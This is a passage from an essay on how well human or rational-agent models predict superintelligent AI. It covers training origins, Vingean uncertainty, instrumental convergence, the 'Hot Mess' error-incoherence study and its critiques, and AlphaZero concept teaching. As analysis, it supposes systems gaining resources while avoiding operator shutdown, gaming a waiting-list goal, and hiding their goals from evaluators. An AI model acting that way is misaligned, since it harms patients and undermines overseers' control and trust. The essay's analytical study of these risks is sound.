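Suppose a delivery robot gives 10 points to a completed delivery and nothing to a charged battery. If it can't make a delivery without charging, but has a 90% chance of making it after charging, then charging is worth 9 points. If the customer cancels, the robot has no reason to charge. A hungry person still wants to eat when their afternoon plans fall through. Even curiosity could work like the robot's charging, because a machine might look for new information only because information often turns out to be useful.

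Nobody builds today's language models this way. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tendencies led to reward, whether or not the system represents them as means to an end. A robot that always charged before its successful deliveries could learn to seek out chargers for their own sake. It would then have something like a drive, which people may not share. The freedom from outdated motives that Yudkowsky lists therefore remains conjecture, and achieving it may require a different training method.

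The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes approaches motives through the brain. He divides it into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning part starts with little knowledge and builds up a model of the world. The steering part contains innate circuits for things like hunger, pain and social feeling, and its signals tell the learning part what is good or bad. Take a child who tries cake for the first time:

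1. The steering part responds to the sugar with a signal that amounts to "good".
2. The learning part comes to expect this signal at the sight of a cake, and later at the thought of one.
3. The child thinks of asking for cake, the thought brings the expected signal with it, and the child starts planning how to persuade a parent.

The learning part produces everything clever in the plan, but without the steering part the child would have had no reason to make it. If the same learning part were connected to a signal that rewards finished proofs, it should learn to make plans for finishing proofs instead.

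Copying how humans learn doesn't copy human motives. Developers who want a capable machine have a strong reason to reproduce human learning, because most of the ability comes from it. They have much less reason to reproduce hunger, jealousy or the fear of heights, and they can write their own reward instead. They might want to reproduce compassion, but they would have to find out how the human circuits for it work. A machine could therefore understand people's feelings in great detail, as facts about the world, without caring about them.

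The argument depends on the two parts being fairly separate, and neuroscientists disagree about how much innate structure the cortex has. If human motives are partly built into the cortex, a faithful copy of it would include some of them. A good learner may also need some drives, such as an interest in surprising things. But learning well does not seem to require a taste for sugar or revenge, so the argument probably still holds for many of the motives that make people recognisably human.

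### Four origins

How human a superintelligence would be therefore depends a great deal on where it came from.

| Origin | Parts and their connections | Motives | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Human | Human, if the copy includes the steering part | Human |
| Brain-like learning | Similar to the human learning part | Set by the developers' reward | Those that come from learning as people do |
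| Training on human text | Different, with some similar functions | Learned from descriptions, then changed by further training | Some human, some not |
| Self-play or reinforcement learning alone | Whatever engineers build and training produces | Shaped by the reward | Mostly from gaps in training |

An emulation, which simulates a particular person's brain in detail, keeps more human limits and motives than other designs do. But it may not stay human for long, because its circumstances would be so strange. If it ran at a thousand times normal speed, a one-minute wait for a person's answer would feel like almost 17 hours. It would have a human need for company, but only other emulations would be fast enough to provide it. Engineers could also copy or edit it, giving it several of the advantages on Yudkowsky's list alongside human drives that evolved without those advantages.

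A machine that learned as the cortex does would be closer to humans in structure, while a language model trained on text is closer in behaviour, so neither is simply more human than the other. The brain-like machine might have human working memory and habits of attention, yet want nothing that a person wants. The language model has an unfamiliar structure, but it talks like a person, can describe jealousy better than most people who feel it, and shares some human biases.

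It is unclear how much of human motivation a language model acquires by learning to predict what people write. To continue a story about a jealous man, the model has to represent what jealousy would lead him to do. Representing a motive isn't the same as having one, but a system that acts on its own continuations might still do what the jealous man would do. Developers then train the model to act as a particular kind of assistant, and this changes which of these motives show up in its behaviour.

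Training by self-play carries over the fewest human limits and motives. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules and games against itself, and hunger and the desire for companionship play no role in how it plays. Any resemblance to human play comes from the games themselves, because some strategies work well for any player.

Current reasoning models are trained first on human text and then with reinforcement learning. If developers keep increasing reinforcement learning, later systems could lose human habits that don't help them earn rewards. They might also keep or even strengthen the habits that do, as Kim and colleagues' small models did when they began to argue with themselves.

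## Predicting a reasoner more capable than its observer

Knowing how developers trained a system may help an observer guess which human habits it has kept, but not which plans it will make. A system that reasons better than its observer will sometimes find actions the observer would never have thought of. Writers on AI call this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An editor once rejected Vinge's story about such a mind, telling him that no one could write it.

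### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted every move. But they knew it would look for winning positions, so they could predict the result of a game better than the individual moves.

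If a spectator has an even chance of guessing each move a program makes, the chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. But if the program's rating is 800 points higher than its opponent's, the Elo formula gives it 99% of the points on average, so the spectator can be almost certain which player will do better.

Arbital also describes an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities that the spectator assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The spectator therefore has the same expectations about either player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably a good one that the spectator had missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

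In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. To make this prediction, the passenger must know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough.

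One objection, raised in *Seq Rerun: Belief in Intelligence*, is that coin tosses also follow an unpredictable path to a predictable result. Nobody can predict one fair toss, but 10,000 tosses will give between 4,900 and 5,100 heads about 95% of the time. This pattern is therefore not enough to identify intelligence. Unlike a coin, an intelligent agent adjusts when something gets in its way. A driver heading to the airport who finds a road closed takes another and still arrives, but if someone bends the coin, later tosses don't make up for it.

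Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns Vinge's idea into a short proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. Some prediction is still possible. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, and Yampolskiy accepts that observers can do better than chance. An observer could also predict a program exactly by running a copy of it, though the copy would then be doing the thinking. Arbital adds an exception for very simple, closed domains such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best moves and no machine can surprise them with better ones.

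### Steps, results and limits

Different predictions about a more capable reasoner require an observer to know different things, and the human model is more useful for some predictions than for others.

| Prediction | Example | What it depends on | What the human model can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | The program's next move | The system's knowledge and search | Where it may think longer or make a familiar mistake |
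| Results | Who will win the game | The system's goal and ability | A guess about the goal, if the system has humanlike motives |
| Limits | No player can force a win from a drawn position | Mathematics and physics | Very little |

Human cognition has had some success as a model for predicting the steps in an AI system's reasoning. People's response times predict fairly well which types of problem reasoning models will write most about, but not what the models will write. The value of human cognition for predicting the results of a system's reasoning depends on the system's origin, which largely determines how human its motives are.

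The safest predictions about a superintelligence are about its limits, because some limits apply to any reasoner. AI Impacts calculates that when a pinball bounces between disks, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold at each collision. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk, since 5¹² is about 240 million. A superintelligence couldn't predict the ball's path beyond that point either, unless it could measure the ball's position to less than the width of an atom.

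Yampolskiy also collects several replies to Vinge. Bostrom expected that economic rationality would make some behaviour of competing superintelligences predictable, and that we could learn a lot about the outcome from their creators' values. Michael Nielsen suggested ruling out whatever the laws of physics forbid, which is sound only to the extent that we know those laws. A tenth-century scholar would have ruled out much of what people with the same kind of brain did in the twentieth century.

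### The ideal rational agent

The main alternative to the human model leaves out psychology and treats the system as an ideal rational agent, which has a goal and takes the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, much like the sum in Yudkowsky's goal system. No real system could calculate this for every possible action, so theorists use the model as an approximation.

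The two models can lead to different forecasts. Suppose a hospital puts a system in charge of reducing its waiting list. Under the human model, the system would try familiar remedies first and think harder only if these failed. Under the rational-agent model, it would do whatever shortens the list most, which might include discouraging patients from joining it.

The rational-agent model also predicts that agents with very different goals would share some subgoals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of reaching its goal with its present computers and a 50% chance with more. If an attempt to get more succeeds 90% of the time and has no other downside, it raises the chance to 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 30% = 48%. The calculation is the same whether the goal is to prove a theorem or to sell shoes. An observer may therefore be able to predict that a system will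 try to get more computers without knowing its goal.

Yampolskiy's conclusion that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same subgoals is too strong, because pursuing one of these subgoals can lower an agent's chance of achieving its goal. If more computers would raise a system's chance only to 32%, and a failed attempt to get them would lead the operators to switch it off, trying would lower its overall chance to 28.8%. An observer also can't use the model to determine which goal a system has, or whether it has a stable one.

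### How language models fail on long tasks

If a capable system has the wrong goal, the rational-agent model implies that it will pursue that goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models fail in this way or by acting inconsistently, with no goal behind their errors. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

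error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1. The researchers calculated it in three ways, with similar results. One of these uses squared differences, and for a question with four options, where A is correct, it works out like this:

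| Answers in 100 attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A, B, C and D 25 times each | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A 90 times, B 10 times | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. Harder questions take longer, and difficulty might explain this, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent.

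Model size had a less consistent effect. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose slightly. In a separate experiment, the team trained transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seem to have learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

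Averaging several answers makes errors more coherent because it reduces variance but not bias. If bias² and variance both start at 0.5, averaging eight answers cuts variance to an eighth, and incoherence (the share of error due to variance) falls from 50% to 11%. A system acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't take an irreversible action eight times and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM disagreed in the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026). Hägele and colleagues measure incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, regardless of the total error. A superintelligence with tiny variance and even tinier bias would therefore count as extremely incoherent, although it would hardly ever make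 a mistake.

The third row of the table shows a related problem. A model that is right 90 times and gives the same wrong answer 10 times scores 90%, even though its errors are identical. A system that usually behaved well but occasionally did the same harmful thing in the same situation would get the same score. RobertM's worry about systems that hide their goals is similar, since such systems could look friendly but incoherent while researchers measured them.

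One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues now call the relationship with intelligence "inconsistent" and the effect of longer reasoning their "most robust finding".

Even the effect of longer reasoning may have a simpler explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument can plausibly support only a few of the options on a question, while a long one can support more. The extra scatter would then come from the questions, not the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures that have different causes. The Anthropic paper also cites a survey in which people judged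 more intelligent beings and organisations to be less coherent. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the survey's author had sent it to his friends.

Inconsistent behaviour can also be rational. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random can't be exploited, but an observer who saw only the changing choices might take the player for a hot mess. Most of the experiments use questions with one correct answer, so this possibility doesn't undermine their results, but it is a reason not to extend those results to negotiation or war.

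David Johnston partly defended the study in the comments on RobertM's post. He argued that if training produces a powerful general planner with the wrong goal, its failures should be consistent, so scattered failures are some evidence against that picture. But he thought a fair summary would call the evidence "extremely weak" as a guide to much more capable systems, which seems about right, particularly as the models date from 2025. The study is more useful as a warning about how to interpret surprising actions. On a long task, a strange action may be a mistake, but an observer who assumes that a capable system is always like Deep Blue will think it is clever.

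### Many services instead of one mind

Both the human model and the rational-agent model assume a single mind to predict. Eric Drexler questioned this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that developers could reach superhuman ability through a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One service would develop new services. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent mind could, but none would need a long-term goal of its own.

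In the hospital, one program might forecast how many patients will arrive, another might draw up schedules, and managers would decide what to do with the results. An observer trying to predict what happens would study who gives each program its tasks and who checks the output, much as one would study an organisation. Human psychology would still matter, mainly for predicting what the managers do.

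This model's weakness is that people have reasons to connect the services. If a job passes through 20 programs and a person takes an hour to check each result, the checks alone take 20 hours. A competitor who lets another program check the results could finish in minutes, and the combined system might then behave like a single agent. Developers have so far combined elements of both designs. Anthropic's internal AI agents, for example, are separate workers, but they run on general models that can do many kinds of work.

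### Neither human nor mechanical

In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject two stereotypes about AI. Anthropomorphism is the assumption that an AI must be like a person and will, for instance, resent working without pay. Mechanomorphism is the assumption that it must be like a simple machine and will, for instance, carry on with a task blindly because it can't understand what its operators meant. They expect superintelligence to be extremely dangerous, but they reject arguments based on either assumption, even when those arguments support that conclusion.

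In 1989 Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him. In the first game of their 1996 match, Deep Blue gave up a pawn for a long-term advantage, and he called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". He had thought that a computer couldn't understand the value of such a sacrifice. Deep Blue judged positions crudely, but it searched far enough ahead to find the advantage. Kasparov won that match and lost the next one a year later. His mistake was arguably to expect a machine to play like a person who lacked intuition, when it could find the same moves by searching.

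Yudkowsky and Soares recommend looking at how developers made a particular AI and how it behaves. For the hospital's system, that would mean finding out what its training rewarded, then testing it on old records to see whether it shortens the list by getting patients treated. This is good advice, but a system's usual behavior may not reveal its weaknesses. KataGo had played many games of Go at a superhuman level before researchers looked for its weakness with ring-shaped groups. Tests on today's systems may also miss abilities that appear only in more capable ones.

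Researchers studying a system directly need ideas about what to look for, and the human model can supply them. For example, researchers looked for a workspace in Claude because of a theory about the brain. A mistaken comparison with people does little harm when used this way, because an experiment can expose the mistake.

### A third order of cognition

Some writers try to extend the human model upwards. The forum post *Third-order cognition as a model of superintelligence* (2025) starts with two existing levels. First-order cognition covers perception, simple learning and choosing actions, and second-order cognition is metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thoughts. The post's author proposes that superintelligence would add a third level, which has to meet three conditions:

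1. It identifies with a second-order being, such as a person, which shares information with it in return.
2. Second-order thought can't fully understand it, however much time and memory it has.
3. It exchanges information with the lower levels in both directions.

One proposed test of the second condition is prediction. A third-order system might, for example, predict a person's thought before the person has it, more accurately than any second-order reasoner could.

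That test is too easy to pass, because the program that judged people's personalities from their Facebook likes better than their friends did hardly had a higher order of thought. A commenter on the post similarly suggested that prediction may need a lot of data but little intelligence. The commenter also argued that people can already think about their own metacognition. The author replied that such thinking is still metacognition, because people can understand it.

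This reply relies on the definition, and the author admits in a footnote that the argument risks being circular. The author defines superintelligence as beyond our understanding and then infers a new level from our inability to understand it. The conditions also aren't specific to superintelligence, since the author thinks that a person together with a large corporation might meet them, and perhaps even a chimpanzee together with a researcher.

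The author also hopes that a person and a superintelligence could form one being, which would value human life as part of itself. One objection, generated by an OpenAI model he had asked to criticise the draft, was that the person might become the junior partner, with no way to resist if the machine's goals changed. He said he had no good answer. A further level of thought remains possible, as it does for Bostrom's quality superintelligence, but the proposal doesn't identify any problem that such a level would solve.

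### No single scale to extend

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has no single scale because it consists of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale. A squirrel can remember where it has hidden thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody calls squirrels superhuman. Zoologists can't rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly therefore calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He expects machines to think in new ways, much as airplanes fly with fixed wings and propellers instead of flapping like birds.

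Kelly adds that designers always face trade-offs, so no single mind can outdo specialists at everything. He also asks why the limits of intelligence should lie far above us, and whether we might already be at the maximum.

His first point agrees with the case for treating AI as a strange intelligence and has the same weakness, since a system could still beat people on every scale. The scales may also be related. In the story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, which apriiori (2025) quotes in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, a character says that a difference in chess ratings consists of many small differences in skill, most of which favor the same player. That is why one rating can predict the winner quite well even though chess takes many skills.

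Kelly wrote before the rise of large language models, and the argument from trade-offs has also weakened since then. A single model can now write software, translate and solve competition mathematics problems. Specialised chess engines are still far better at chess, but a general system can run one when needed. People are clearly below the maximum possible ability in chess and Go, but that doesn't settle where the maximum lies in science or politics, which have no comparable ratings.

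### Learning AlphaZero's ideas afterwards

Even when people can't predict a superhuman move, they may be able to understand it later. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and chess players don't, and to teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters. They did this in several steps:

1. They looked for concepts as directions in the network's internal activity. For each one, they used an optimisation method that favours directions involving few of the network's features. They drew on AlphaZero's search as well as its network, so they could find ideas behind a whole plan.
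2. They kept concepts that contained information present in AlphaZero's games and missing from human ones.
3. They checked whether another AI system could learn each concept and use it to solve a task, and dropped the concepts that it couldn't use.
4. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles. The grandmasters tried to solve some, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried again.

After seeing AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters found more of the moves that fitted its concepts. In one position, most players would capture a pawn and continue attacking on one side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn early which ideas belong in which kinds of position, whereas AlphaZero, which had no such training, combines ideas more freely. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood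 AlphaZero's plans.

This is encouraging evidence that people can understand some superhuman reasoning after the fact. But the study compared only four players with their own earlier attempts, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers had also excluded every concept that the other AI system couldn't learn, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could grasp. Grandmasters are close enough to AlphaZero in skill to follow a good example, and chess makes it fairly easy to check whether a plan works. A beginner might learn nothing from the same queen move, and people might learn as little from a system much further ahead of them.
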